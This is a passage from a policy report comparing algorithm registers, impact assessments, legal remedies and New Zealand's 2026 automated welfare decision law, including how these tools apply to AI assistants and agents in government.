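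This is partly because only nine of the form's 65 risk questions ask for a written explanation. The department answered that it had documented its bias tests, data checks and audit trails, but many of those documents are not public, so readers have to take many of its answers on trust. Simply counting the visa assessment as one of 32 would miss these gaps.

### New Zealand's unpublished assessments

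New Zealand has no count of the government algorithms that comply with its Algorithm Charter. In December 2025 Bocacao searched the website of each signatory for the word "algorithm" and found one agency-wide list, from the Ministry of Justice. No agency had published an assessment made with the 2023 toolkit. Agencies that had introduced AI tools had completed only privacy impact assessments, such as the state accident insurer's March 2025 assessment of its Agent Copilot tool.

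A search for one word would miss a list headed "predictive models" or a document that an agency posted somewhere other than its main site. Agencies also release some assessments when people request them under the Official Information Act, so there may be completed assessments that nobody has requested. But the 2021 charter review had already called public reporting fragmented and incomplete, and the right to request a document is of little use to citizens who don't know it exists.

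The government has promised a central AI register by 2027. Bocacao argues that it could produce a basic one much sooner, because agencies should already have the information. They answered the stocktake in 2018 and a cross-agency survey on AI in 2024, and their internal risk registers should list their high-risk algorithms. The government's data website also runs on the same software as Canada's portal, so officials could begin by adding a label for assessments. Bocacao's minimum entry would give the algorithm's purpose, where and when the agency uses it, and the agency's answers to the toolkit's threshold questions. For a system above the threshold, the agency would add the date of the last review, the reviewer's job title or qualification, and what it did about the findings. If there was no recent review, the agency would have to justify the lack of one.

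That last item goes further than Canada's register, but limiting the new register to AI could create the same gap as in Canada. An AI-only register would probably leave out algorithms that New Zealand already knows have gone wrong, such as the Southern district's waiting-list formula. The charter avoids this problem by covering algorithms of any kind.

### Pressure to comply

Bocacao argues that publication can partly substitute for enforcement where no law provides it. If most agencies list their systems, those that do not will look badly governed, and their managers will want to fix that. Publication would also let agencies copy each other's safeguards.

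Publicity may have led Canadian departments to publish more assessments. Redden's count made national news when 18 assessments were public, and departments have since published 14 more. But a year earlier the directive had begun to cover internal decisions such as hiring, and departments kept launching new systems, so the total might have risen anyway. It is easier to show that the assessments are useful. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, has criticised the assessment process, but according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the published assessments are his main public source of information on the systems that affect his clients' cases.

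Das and colleagues argue that a register can offer "visibility without contestability". A woman whose housing benefit is three weeks late might look up the benefit office in a register like Canada's and find the ranking software, its supplier's name and a sentence about reducing workloads. She would not find out whether the software had flagged her application, what the official did with the score or whom to ask for a correction. The office could still point to its entry as proof of openness, and a minister might accept that.

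Registers put reputational pressure on managers through the journalists and lawyers who read them as part of their work. Contestability matters to someone with one late payment, who needs a notice in her own letter and a person to call. A register cannot replace that letter, but it would be unfair to judge it only as an appeals system. Reputational pressure also varies between departments. A department whose clients vote has more to fear from a bad headline than one whose clients are visa applicants abroad. The immigration department publishes assessments anyway, so fear of embarrassment cannot be the only motive.

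Reputational pressure works only if outsiders can see who has not complied, and Canada's register does not show this. Outsiders cannot tell whether an institution with no entries has no AI or has not disclosed it, or whether a system with no assessment is exempt or in breach. Two small changes would help. Every institution covered by the directive could file an entry, even if only to declare that it has no systems, and each system's entry could either link to its assessment, as Scassa suggests, or explain why it does not need one. A journalist could then check a department's claim that its scoring software is exempt because it was bought in 2019, and the entries together would show how many systems need an assessment, which outsiders now have to guess.

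## Who can make a department comply

Suppose the woman whose housing benefit is three weeks late is finally refused it. The ranking software flagged her application, and an official concluded that she had understated her income, which she disputes. Reading the department's register entry will not get her the money, so she needs someone with the power to change the decision.

| Route | New Zealand | Canada (federal) | Singapore |
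|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | An independent tribunal can replace the decision | An independent tribunal can replace the decision on most benefits, but not on a visitor visa | Usually the agency itself reconsiders |
| Privacy complaint | The Commissioner can order the agency to fix a breach; a tribunal can award up to NZ$350,000 | The Commissioner can recommend changes | No regulator has power over agencies |
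| Ombudsman | Can recommend a remedy | No general federal ombudsman exists | No ombudsman exists |
| Human rights complaint | A tribunal can order the agency to stop and award up to NZ$350,000 | A tribunal can order the department to stop and award lost income, plus up to C$40,000 | No human rights commission exists |
| Judicial review | The High Court can cancel the decision | The Federal Court can cancel the decision | The High Court can cancel the decision |

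### Appeals and complaints

In New Zealand, someone refused a benefit first asks Work and Income, the welfare ministry's benefits service, to review the decision. If officials stand by it, the case goes to a committee made up of a community representative and two ministry employees who had no part in the decision. The applicant can then appeal to the Social Security Appeal Authority, an independent tribunal. In Canada, a person refused a federal benefit such as the old age pension asks the department to reconsider and can then appeal to the Social Security Tribunal.

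An appeal tests whether she is entitled to the benefit, so she does not have to prove anything about the software, and her payslips may be enough. But a successful appeal does not change the software. Appeals also do little for most of the people the software harms. Of the 500 applicants it flags, 400 have made no mistake, and most of those 400 will get their money late but have no refusal to appeal against.

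An ombudsman is better suited to complaints about delay. New Zealand's Ombudsman can investigate how an agency treats people, demand its documents and recommend a remedy, but generally does not take a case if the person could appeal to a tribunal. The agency may reject the recommendation, although few want an adverse report to go to parliament. The Ombudsman has more power over official information. If the ministry refused to release its assessment of the ranking software, the Ombudsman could recommend release, and the ministry would have to comply by law unless Cabinet overrode the recommendation. Canada has ombudsmen for taxpayers and veterans, but none for benefit or visa applicants in general. Since 2019, its Information Commissioner has been able to order departments to release records.

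If the refusal was based on a wrong income figure, privacy law lets the woman see her file and ask for a correction. In New Zealand she can also take a privacy complaint to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. In Canada the Privacy Act lets her sue mainly when a department refuses to give her the information it holds about her, so she has little redress if the department misused it.

A human rights complaint could address unfairness between groups, which privacy law doesn't address. Both countries prohibit discrimination on the basis of family status, and the commission in each can send a dispute towards a tribunal. Proving discrimination is harder, because an applicant can't see how others were treated. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 applicants are single parents, and the software flags 200 of them (8%) and 300 of the 7,500 couples (4%). Each single parent sees only her own letter, while the department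 holds the other 9,999 files. Even if she had the totals, the department could argue that single parents' applications contain more errors, and she would need the results of the checks to respond.

Visa applicants have fewer options. A person refused a visitor visa to Canada cannot appeal and can only apply again or seek judicial review. The Canadian Human Rights Act generally excludes foreigners outside the country, so most of the visitor visa applicants whose posts Das and colleagues studied could not complain of discrimination by nationality. New Zealand's Immigration Act bars even judicial review when officials refuse a temporary visa to someone abroad.

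In Singapore the woman would ask the agency to reconsider, and might ask her member of parliament to write on her behalf, as residents commonly do. The courts can review agencies' decisions, but in immigration cases the Immigration Act limits them to procedural questions. TraceTogether showed that a member of parliament can get results quickly, but this depends on the member's interest in the case, and a question in parliament is a clumsy way to correct one person's income figure.

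### What the courts have said

A court that finds against the agency on judicial review usually cancels the decision and sends the case back to another official, who may refuse again for better reasons. A lawyer can easily cost more than a year of the benefit.

Canadian applicants have tried to challenge decisions because software was used in making them. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant challenged a work permit refusal, partly because the immigration department had used Chinook, the tool that condenses applicants' files. The Federal Court dismissed the case. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The court reviewed whether the decision was reasonable, which did not depend on whether the department had used artificial intelligence.

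This approach makes sense because an official's use of a tool does not make a sound decision unsound, and a bad decision is open to challenge either way. But the court works from the written reasons and the file. If a letter plausibly explains why someone's income is too high, the court has little reason to ask why the department checked that person and not a neighbour, or whether it completed the assessment that Canada's directive requires. A department could therefore breach the directive and still win the case. The court did not decide *Haghshenas* on the basis of the directive, so the case does not settle what happens when an applicant proves a breach.

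In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the federal prison service's psychological and risk tests. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, argued that nobody had shown the tests worked for Indigenous people. The service had known of this concern for years and kept using them. The court declared that the service had broken its duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners. The court did not ban the tests, and left the service to work out how to comply.

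Ewert won because the duty was in an act of parliament. Canada's directive also requires departments to test for bias, but it is a Treasury Board instruction rather than a statute. Since *Baker v. Canada* (1999), Canadian courts have treated official guidelines as a useful sign of what is reasonable, but not as law. An applicant could therefore argue that a department acted unreasonably by ignoring the directive. The argument would be strongest if the missing step plausibly affected the result, for example if a bias test would have found the fault that led to the refusal.

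New Zealand's charter gives applicants even less to rely on. According to *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, by the law firm Buddle Findlay, the charter is voluntary because agencies that already had their own data policies feared extra work for little benefit. The government had faced similar objections to an accessibility charter in 2018 and made it voluntary rather than weaken it. It also decided against a new oversight body, partly because the 2018 stocktake suggested that existing rules already covered many algorithms. Members of the public who commented on the draft worried about accountability.

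A New Zealand court might hold a signatory of the algorithm charter to a clear public promise, because agencies can create a legitimate expectation that they will follow a stated procedure. The commitment to provide a channel for challenging decisions could be clear enough. The commitment to regular peer review probably is not, because it sets no interval and does not define a reviewer. An agency could also argue that its own risk rating put the algorithm outside the charter.

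### Enforcement from the centre in Canada

Since applicants cannot directly enforce the directive, most of the pressure on departments has to come from the Treasury Board. In its 2024 proposals, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed "increase and verify departmental compliance" as one of its aims. Before a system launched, an assistant deputy minister would approve a summary of how it was fair, effective and transparent and met the directive's requirements, and send it to the Secretariat. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of these summaries. The 2025 text kept much of the draft, but it is unclear whether it kept the compliance summary.

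A signed summary would make it harder for a senior official to plead ignorance. It would also give the Secretariat a list of systems about to launch, helping it spot missing assessments. It would not be an inspection, since the signatory runs the programme that would use the system. Under the same proposals, the government's chief information officer would monitor departments and recommend actions to them, but the proposals do not give that officer the power to stop a launch.

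The penalties are severe on paper. The older text allowed any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board thought appropriate. The 2024 draft instead refers to the government's general framework for managing compliance. Measures under that framework range from extra reporting and training to removing a department's spending authority, and individuals can be dismissed. The Secretariat's presentation sets a goal of raising compliance but gives no example of a penalty that the Treasury Board had imposed under the directive.

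The stronger penalties are badly suited to the problem. If the Treasury Board cut a benefit office's spending authority because it had not published a questionnaire, applicants would wait longer for their money. Ministers on the board would also be punishing their cabinet colleagues' departments. Requiring approval before launch is more practical, because withholding it delays only the software. The directive already requires the Treasury Board's approval to operate a level IV system. The Secretariat could extend this requirement to level III without the full board reviewing each system.

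Canada's Auditor General is independent of the departments and can obtain their internal records. The office could ask each department why a system has no published assessment, and calculate an actual compliance rate to replace the range of 44% to 94% in the previous section. New Zealand's Auditor-General could do the same for the charter. Neither can order a department to change a system, and both choose from a very large number of possible subjects. Singapore's auditors have found weak IT controls by inspecting systems directly, but an audit of fairness would need statisticians as well as accountants.

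### New Zealand's "paper mandates"

New Zealand has no direct counterpart to the Treasury Board's directive. Its closest equivalent to a central authority on government AI is the Government Digital Delivery Agency, which took over the work of the Government Chief Digital Officer on 1 April 2026, according to the agency's own notice. The agency inherited the Public Service AI Framework and the promises of an AI register and an assurance model by 2027.

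Three months later, *Delivering Digital Government* (Littlewood, Gray and Crockett, 2026), a review for the Public Service Commissioner, found that the agency had only "paper mandates", with little control over how other agencies fund, design or buy technology. Other agencies saw it as a cost manager to work around. It had low credibility, despite costing NZ$42 million a year and having 170 staff. One agency sought its help with a new national compliance system but ended up relying on outside consultants.

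The reviewers counted 272 uses of AI across 70 agencies, of which only 20%, or about 54, were operational. They thought many of the others duplicated each other. The information for a basic register therefore seems to exist already. The central agency's task also looks manageable, because a small team could examine 54 systems one by one.

Littlewood and colleagues recommended a smaller, more expert agency that sets strategy and standards, checks projects and negotiates the largest contracts. Other agencies would deliver the projects. Committees of senior officials and ministers would approve digital spending, and a project that bypassed them would get no money. The model is Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which has no statutory enforcement powers, but its advice feeds directly into spending decisions.

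Control over funding would probably work better than the charter's voluntary promises, because an agency cannot ignore it. But it would cover only projects that need new money. According to the reviewers, about 80% of Australia's government technology spending comes from agencies' existing budgets and never goes through project approval. A benefit office would not have to ask anyone before adding a scoring feature to software it already rents.

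The review also had a narrow purpose, which was to find out how to speed up digital change and spend public money well. The reviewers had three weeks. Their list of interviewees includes agencies, suppliers and the public service union, but no privacy or human rights regulator. The proposed agency's long list of duties includes "AI strategy and ethics", but the outcomes the reviewers wanted to measure do not include whether software treats people fairly.

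In November 2026 the Public Service Commission proposed a restructuring that seems to follow the review. News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026) reported, from figures released by the Public Service Association (PSA), the main public service union, that permanent roles would fall from 158, of which 24 were vacant, to 113. The commission would advise other agencies and stop delivering services. The plan would abolish the unit that supports data.govt.nz, the website that hosts the charter, its list of signatories and the assessment toolkit, and did not make clear who would run the site. It would also abolish the Māori digital unit and spread its work across the commission, although Māori partnership is the part of the charter that agencies find hardest.

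The union objected that the commission had announced the change four days after an election, under a caretaker government. Staff had until 2 December to comment, and the new structure is not due until April 2027. A smaller team could still be a stronger overseer if it gained a say over funding. If it lost staff without gaining that say, it would have fewer people to produce the register and the assurance model due by 2027.

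### The 2026 law on automated benefit decisions

While these central controls remained weak, parliament gave one ministry a much wider power to automate. It passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency on 29 May 2026. Urgency meant that the bill skipped the select committee stage, when the public can comment (Crimp, *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*). The bill became law on 4 June (New Zealand Parliament, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, 2026).

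New Zealand's social security amendment law is mainly about welfare and automation in general, so it does not give the country an AI statute. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), an official statement on the bill, describes an automated decision as one with no substantial human involvement. The ministry may approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under the provisions the law specifies. Earlier law allowed automation only for a few purposes, starting with the treatment of child support payments in July 2023.

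The ministry planned three main uses:

- **Regular reviews.** The ministry must review many benefits at least once every 52 weeks. If a person confirms that nothing has changed, the system continues the benefit. If the person does not reply in time, the system suspends it.
- **Medical certificates.** The system processes some certificates when the person reports no change, and suspends the benefit when no certificate arrives.
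- **Children who turn 18.** The system removes the child from a caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver confirms that the child is still dependent and studying.

Staff still have to consider some cases themselves, for instance when someone has reported no change in income, housing costs or disability costs for three years. After a suspension, the ministry cancels most benefits if it hears nothing for eight weeks.

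The ministry soon used its new power. It approved automated reviews, from 1 July 2026, of two benefits for people who raise children other than their own, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). Suppose a grandmother receives one of these benefits and is in hospital when the review letter arrives. The ministry has to give her at least 20 working days' notice where practicable. If she does not answer by the deadline, the system correctly records that she did not reply and suspends the payment, even though she is still entitled to it.

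### Safeguards in the law

The law requires the Ministry of Social Development to have an automated decision-making standard and to keep its use of automation consistent with it. According to the ministry, the 2026 amendments also specify what it must consider in the standard and require it to consult the Human Rights Commissioner as well as the Privacy Commissioner.

The current standard dates from 7 May 2026, three weeks before parliament passed the new law, and the New Zealand Gazette published it in full. Before the ministry automates a decision, it must test for accuracy, bias and discrimination. If it cannot sufficiently reduce a bias, it must put a human back into the process. It must tell people the outcome of an automated decision, who is accountable for it and how to challenge it. A human must handle any challenge and can correct the decision and look beyond the automated step,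 so the grandmother's reviewer could consider her hospital stay as well as the missing reply.

The ministry's chief executive can approve exceptions to the standard. The manager responsible for an automated process can accept the remaining risk of bias, and also the legal risk of automating a decision that calls for judgment. The ministry checks its own compliance, with a full review at least every three years. Unlike Canada's directive at level II and above, the standard does not require an outside reviewer.

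The ministry told parliament that the law did not change anyone's right to appeal or seek judicial review. A benefit claimant can still use every route in the first table, but only after her payments have stopped.

### The case for the law and the objections

Ministers presented the law as a way to use staff time better. The minister, Louise Upston, argued in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) that it would deliver support efficiently and consistently, "without undue drain on resources". The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* gives the example of a winter heating payment, which the ministry grants automatically to more than 900,000 people. Granting it by hand would take an estimated 600 full-time staff eight weeks, or about 13 minutes a payment. Few recipients would gain anything from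 manual processing, and many would wait longer for the money.

The ministry also wanted clearer, more general legal authority for what it already did. It said in its analysis that it was using automation in processes that involve discretion, while clear authority existed only for child support payments. Parliament was therefore partly authorising an existing practice, which weakens the claim that the law created automated welfare decisions. Officials blacked out most of the explanation of the problem as legally privileged, so readers cannot tell how serious they thought the legal risk was.

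The ministry expected the wider package of automation measures to save NZ$158 million over five years, but attributed only about NZ$20.5 million of that to this bill, from the new process for children who turn 18. CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) argues that a system designed to save money will push towards refusals, and links the law to NZ$55 million less in benefits over four years. But the charity itself says that saving comes with cuts to a particular hardship payment, so it is weak evidence about what automation does. The concern still has some basis, because the new process for 18-year-olds saves money when caregivers do not reply.

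The strongest disagreement is over how broad the power is. Work and Income's *Modernising our processes* says the ministry will automate only decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion, and that the technology is not generative AI. The power the ministry described to parliament is wider, and the ministry's standard also covers algorithms derived from data, including machine learning. A future minister could expand automation a long way without returning to parliament. Singapore had a similar problem when a statutory police power overrode ministers' assurances about TraceTogether data.

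Some of the government's own advisers raised the same point. The Privacy Commissioner welcomed the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the general power, and the Legislation Design and Advisory Committee, which advises on the quality of bills, warned about the risks of so broad a provision. The ministry strengthened oversight in response but kept the general power for flexibility. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had already noted that the Privacy Act does not expressly cover automated decisions, and had asked for specific protections. The ministry conceded in its analysis that the Treaty of Waitangi principles of active protection and equity "may not be satisfied", and that it had not consulted Māori on the specific proposals. The later statement to parliament again mentioned the lack of consultation but left out the concession about the Treaty principles.

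The union opposed the law on other grounds. In *Government Cuts* (2026), the PSA accused ministers of rushing the bill, using AI as an excuse to cut 8,700 public service jobs, and taking the same path as Australia's Robodebt scheme. It also called automated decisions in welfare, justice and health a threat to Māori data sovereignty. The union, which represents the people whose jobs are at stake, welcomed AI that makes them more productive.

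Robodebt sent people demands for welfare debts that it calculated by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, which was often wrong for people with irregular work. The comparison with New Zealand's reviews is partly fair. Both systems put the burden on the claimant to respond, and both act on thousands of people before a human looks at any of their cases, so a mistake in a rule or an address file would spread just as fast in New Zealand. But New Zealand's reviews do not create false debts, and a law authorising automation would not have made Robodebt's arithmetic lawful.

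In August, Waatea News' *Welfare Warning* carried another warning from the union after reports that the ministry had wrongly suspended some payments following a law change. The cause could have been confusing rules, too few staff or faulty software, and only faulty software would be evidence against automation itself. If the ministry published how many automatic suspensions its reviewers reversed, outsiders could tell these causes apart.

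### What the Maxim Institute proposed

The union found unexpected support from the Maxim Institute, a think tank that the union calls conservative. The institute released *Algorithmic Government* (Henderson and Scrimgeour, 2026) on 4 June, the day the bill became law. Henderson and Scrimgeour accept that AI can make government more productive and responsive, but they want it to support human judgment, not replace it, in decisions that affect people's rights. They fear that AI will spread through government piecemeal until officials merely supervise systems they no longer control.

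The Maxim Institute's summary makes four recommendations. The government should publish an AI register that states how much autonomy each system has. Contracts should secure inspection rights and let agencies move to another model. Training should teach staff how to use a system and how to judge its output independently. For important decisions, officials should record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation.

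The recommendation that officials record their own view before seeing the score is the most useful for the benefit office, because it would measure the automation bias that Canada's directive does not address. Suppose officials would hold 120 payments after reading the 500 flagged applications without the scores, but 450 after seeing the scores. The office would then know how much the scores change their decisions. However, officials would have to decide each file twice, and they would still know that the software had flagged it. The method also would not help the grandmother whose benefit stopped automatically, because no official formed a view of her case. The register and the right to a human review matter more for her.

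### What soft rules add to a statutory power

The ministry signed the Algorithm Charter, and its 2023 standard listed the charter among the documents that shaped it (New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2023)). The 2026 version does not mention the charter. Comparing the two shows which promises the ministry has turned into rules:

| Charter commitment | Ministry's 2026 standard |
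|---|---|
| Transparency | Stronger: the ministry must also inform each person affected |
| Partnership with Māori | Absent, apart from a general duty to follow other ministry policies |
| Consulting the people affected | Absent; the ministry must weigh the impact on them |
| Understanding data and managing bias | Stronger: a human must take part if bias remains too high |
| Regular peer review | Replaced by internal certification and a compliance review |
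| Human oversight | Stronger: a human must review any challenge and can correct the decision |

Because the law ties automation to the standard, someone could argue in court that a suspension without the required notice was outside the ministry's power. Nobody could make that argument about the charter. For visas, Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act has allowed automated systems to make decisions since 2015, but it doesn't tie that power to a standard on bias or notice. Those safeguards are in the directive, so an applicant whose department ignores them has to argue that the decision was unreasonable.

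The charter still adds what the statute leaves out. It calls for agencies to consult people and work with Māori, and it applies to software that only advises an official. The benefit office's ranking tool falls outside the ministry's standard if an official makes a genuine decision about each file, because the decision is then not automated, but the charter still covers the tool. Most of the algorithm uses that raised concerns in the 2018 stocktake were advisory.

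A statutory duty to publish can also be narrow. In October 2025 the Ministry of Social Development (2025) told someone who had asked for official information that its website listed two automated processes. Its impact analysis describes automation across a range of services, including the winter payments to 900,000 people. The unlisted processes presumably predate the standard. A charter that applied to every algorithm, old or new, should have led the ministry to disclose them, but the ministry could sign it and leave them off the list without consequence.

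CCS Disability Action wants the ministry to stop automating decisions on disability benefits until the Law Commission, the government's independent adviser on law reform, completes a review of automated government decisions and parliament enacts its safeguards. That would be slow, and stopping existing automation could delay payments to the people the charity represents. The ministry could act more quickly by amending its own standard, either to remove the chief executive's power to approve exceptions or to require the ministry to publish each exception with reasons. It could later reverse the change, so the safeguard would be firmer if parliament put it in the act.

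## Whether the tools work for AI assistants and agents

New Zealand's automated benefit reviews follow a fixed rule that stops a person's payment if they do not reply by the deadline. Officials can name such a process, describe its decision and test it, as charters, scored questionnaires and contract clauses call for. This is harder with generative AI, because many agencies have given staff a general-purpose assistant to use for whatever they are working on, and a few have begun to test AI agents.

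The older instruments assume that an agency can point to one identifiable system, that the system supports one defined decision, that the version officials assessed stays in use, that an official really checks the output, and that the supplier can answer questions about the product. Software that ranks benefit applications comes close to meeting all five assumptions.

These measures would be harder to apply to two other tools in the same benefit office. One is an assistant such as Copilot, which all staff can open. The other is an agent that handles housing benefit claims. It reads a claim, emails the applicant for missing documents, compares the stated income with tax records and, if the income looks too high, drafts a refusal for an official to sign.

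### Five assumptions, two tools

The office can easily name the assistant, but the name gives an assessor very little information. Under the scope guide of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the directive covers summarising an applicant's details for the official who decides eligibility, but not drafting documents, so an official can use the same assistant for one task that the directive covers and another that it doesn't. The department could assess each use instead of the software, for example "summarising housing claims with Copilot", and forbid any use that it has not assessed, but that works only for uses that managers know about. The guide also counts using a system for a different service as a significant modification, which requires a new assessment, and staff can start using an assistant for a new service at any time.

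An agent is easier to identify than an assistant, because someone has to build it and give it access to data such as tax records. But its limits are less clear, because a language model, written instructions, a database connection and an email tool all shape its behaviour, and it may hand tasks to other agents. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, tie it to a person or department, and track all agents centrally. A government that did this would also have a list of agents for its AI register.

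The assistant supports no decision in particular, and the agent makes a chain of small choices. Canada's scope guide would treat the agent's choices differently if each stood alone:

| Step | Would the directive cover it alone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the applicant has filled in every mandatory field | No | It is a clerical task |
| Summarise the claim for the official | Yes | The summary helps decide eligibility |
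| Choose which documents to request | Probably, unless fixed rules settle the list | The choice needs judgment |
| Add up the household's income by a published formula | No | It is a calculation |
| Recommend a refusal | Yes | An official relies on it to decide |
| Word the refusal letter | No | It is drafting |

The directive covers the whole agent because it applies to any system that supports a decision at any point. Harm can still come from a step that nobody thinks of as a decision. If the agent asks a self-employed cleaner for payslips she does not have, she may give up on her claim. The office will then record the claim as abandoned, and she will have no refusal to appeal.

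Errors also accumulate across steps. If the agent gets each of five steps right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, about 960 of every 10,000 claims would contain at least one mistake. Testing any single step would therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

Model updates are a problem for both tools because the supplier can change the underlying model at any time, and the office may not find out unless its contract includes a change-notice clause. In Canada, an upgrade that makes the model more capable also calls for a new assessment. Canadian officials suggest one to three months for a peer review, so if a supplier upgraded four times a year and each upgrade needed its own review, reviewing would take four to twelve months of every year. IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk, with a light check for a reworded instruction and a full review for a new model. This would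 save work on small changes, but model upgrades would still need full reviews.

The fourth assumption is that an official really checks the system's output. With an assistant, the person who asks for a summary of a file is usually the only one who reads it, and may have asked because they had no time to read the file. With an agent, the official faces a queue of finished letters. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to review them, because very few changes or very fast approvals may mean that people are approving proposals without checking them.

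The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If officials reject 10 of 1,000 draft refusals, they may have caught all of the agent's mistakes or only 10 of 100 mistakes. To find out, the office could have other officials decide a random 100 of the same claims without seeing the drafts. If their decisions differ from about one draft, the low override rate is reassuring. If they differ from about ten, the original officials are missing most of the mistakes.

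The most important question is why the software produced a particular result, and the supplier often cannot answer it. IMDA warns that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out may not accurately describe what it did. Canada's directive requires an explanation with a refusal at level II and above, and an agent could supply one that is fluent but wrong. However, a well-built agent logs, in order, every record it opened and every message it sent. Neither a human official nor the ranking software normally leaves this much detail, so an appeal tribunal might learn more from the agent's log than from an official's memory.

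### What each instrument would catch

| Instrument | Copilot for all staff | Agent that drafts refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Charter's risk matrix (New Zealand) | Little, because most uses are harmless and the typical use looks low risk | The high stakes, if the agency rates itself honestly |
| Scored impact assessment (Canada) | Nothing, unless the department assesses a particular use | The need for a human decision, if the score reaches level III |
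| Contract clause | Misuse of officials' prompts, and model changes if the supplier must give notice | The same, and missing logs if the contract requires them |
| Privacy impact assessment | Personal files that staff paste into the tool | Excessive access to tax records |

The charter's matrix rates the risk of unintended outcomes in standard operations. Staff mostly use an assistant for tidying and summarising, so an agency could fairly rate the tool low risk, in which case the charter only "could" apply. That rating would not reflect the few officials who use it on benefit claims. The matrix would work better for the agent, since errors are probable and losing a housing benefit is serious.

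In the invented figures for the ranking software, it scored 95 out of 169 for risk on Canada's questionnaire. Suppose the agent gets the same answers, except that it scores the maximum for its capabilities and for its opaque algorithm, which adds 14 points. Its 109 points put it in level III. With the 15% deduction for good safeguards, it has 92.65 points, or 55%, which is still level III, so an official must make the final decision. The agent therefore scores as riskier than the ranking tool, which the same deduction would lower to level II.

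That result depends on the supplier's answers. Few departments know how the developer of a large language model collected its training data, and unknown answers get the lowest score. If unknown answers lower the data score from 34 to 23, the agent's total falls to 98. The deduction then leaves 83.3 points, just over 49%, which puts the agent at level II, where the software may refuse claims by itself.

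Privacy law covers an agent's mistakes about a person's data better than its mistakes about the rules, even when the family loses its benefit either way. If the agent invents an income figure, the applicant can ask for a correction. But if it applies an invented eligibility rule to an accurate income figure, the privacy regulator has little basis to act because the figure is correct.

### The ministry that dropped its AI policy

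New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) is a charter signatory that covers almost 20 portfolios, including immigration. It switched on the AI assistant Copilot in May 2025, and the main public service union says it got a day's notice. At around the same time, the ministry's new internal AI Council told it to write a policy on responsible use.

Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, used papers the ministry released under the Official Information Act to reconstruct what followed. A working group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy staff, drafted a policy. Staff and the union sent in almost 90 submissions between December and late January. They raised concerns about risk assessment, the approval of uses, training, and the draft's omission of Māori data sovereignty and Treaty of Waitangi obligations.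 An internal memo called the submissions useful. In March 2026 the ministry stopped work on the policy without telling the people who had commented.

The ministry dropped the policy because it wanted to "normalise" AI use and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. This reasoning has some merit. An assistant built into Word is more like a spell checker than a visa-scoring system, staff already have rules on security, privacy and official records, and a separate policy can go out of date with the next release. But oversight of technology usually covers security, cost and reliability. It does not obviously cover whether a letter is true, or what partnership with Māori requires when the software runs on a foreign company's servers. Those were among the gaps staff had pointed out, and dropping the policy left them open.

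In the same month, the ministry ran its first trial of AI for ministerial correspondence, the replies that officials draft for ministers to send to the public. Seven people prompted Copilot for drafts, which staff then checked. The assessment found significant efficiency gains if the ministry controlled the process and people reviewed the drafts. It also found invented content, an inappropriate tone, unfilled blanks, and "portfolio overreach", which presumably means drafts that strayed into another minister's responsibilities. Most staff accepted the first draft or made only minor edits. According to the assessment, this raised the risk of errors, but the ministry's existing "robust human review step" kept the risk down.

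The drafts contained invented details, and a reviewer who changes little is unlikely to remove them all. Light editing does not by itself prove carelessness, because a good draft needs few changes. Seven people are too few to give an error rate, and the reported findings do not include how many invented details remained in the final letters. The ministry could have found out by checking every fact in those letters against its files.

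None of the older instruments would have stopped this. The charter does not require an internal AI policy, and a minister's letter could plausibly be rated low risk. Even Canada's mandatory directive excludes drafting that does not affect anyone's rights or interests. Yet someone who writes to the immigration minister about a delayed visa and receives a reply with an invented processing time may book flights because of it.

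The trial's recommendations came from a joint study with Victoria University of Wellington. Under the recommendations, new staff would not use AI for their first six months, so that they learn the work first, and would then use it on harder letters as they gain experience. Within 12 to 24 months, the ministry would extend AI to "all common processes". An agent would sort letters by complexity, find the relevant policy and write the first draft, and might later help with briefings and Cabinet papers. The ministry told RNZ that these were not its own recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them. It said its current work on agents for ministerial letters was separate and at the test stage.

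The public learned of all this about nine months later, because the ministry took more than 100 working days to answer the information request, five times the limit. The charter's transparency commitment would have done little to shorten the delay, since it covers algorithms that inform decisions, and the ministry could argue that drafting software does not inform them.

### Fewer people to check

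The trial's assessment relied on experienced staff as a safeguard, and the government plans to employ fewer of them. IT Brief New Zealand's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), a report by RNZ, traces the plan through 16 official documents. The core public service had 64,500 people earlier in 2026. In April officials were working towards 60,000 by 2029 when the minister responsible, Paul Goldsmith, told them to start from 55,000. They warned that this could add to the risks to performance and suggested allowing two more years.

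The Public Service Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, supported the faster timetable and was open to an even lower number. He wrote that this would need a "higher risk tolerance" from ministers and chief executives and a much more aggressive approach to AI. In May the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that 8,700 jobs would go by 2029 and criticised the public service's "dangerously slow" adoption of digital tools and AI.

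Roche argues that a smaller, less fragmented public service running on shared technology would cost less and serve people better, and that a firm target forces agencies to stop programmes they would otherwise keep. The argument is weakest on AI, because RNZ found little detailed modelling of how agencies would carry out the cuts, what AI would cost or how much work it would save. The Public Service Commission also told ministers that many back-office roles support front-line services indirectly. These roles often include the people who check a department's letters and decisions, so an agency could lose its reviewers while producing more drafts.

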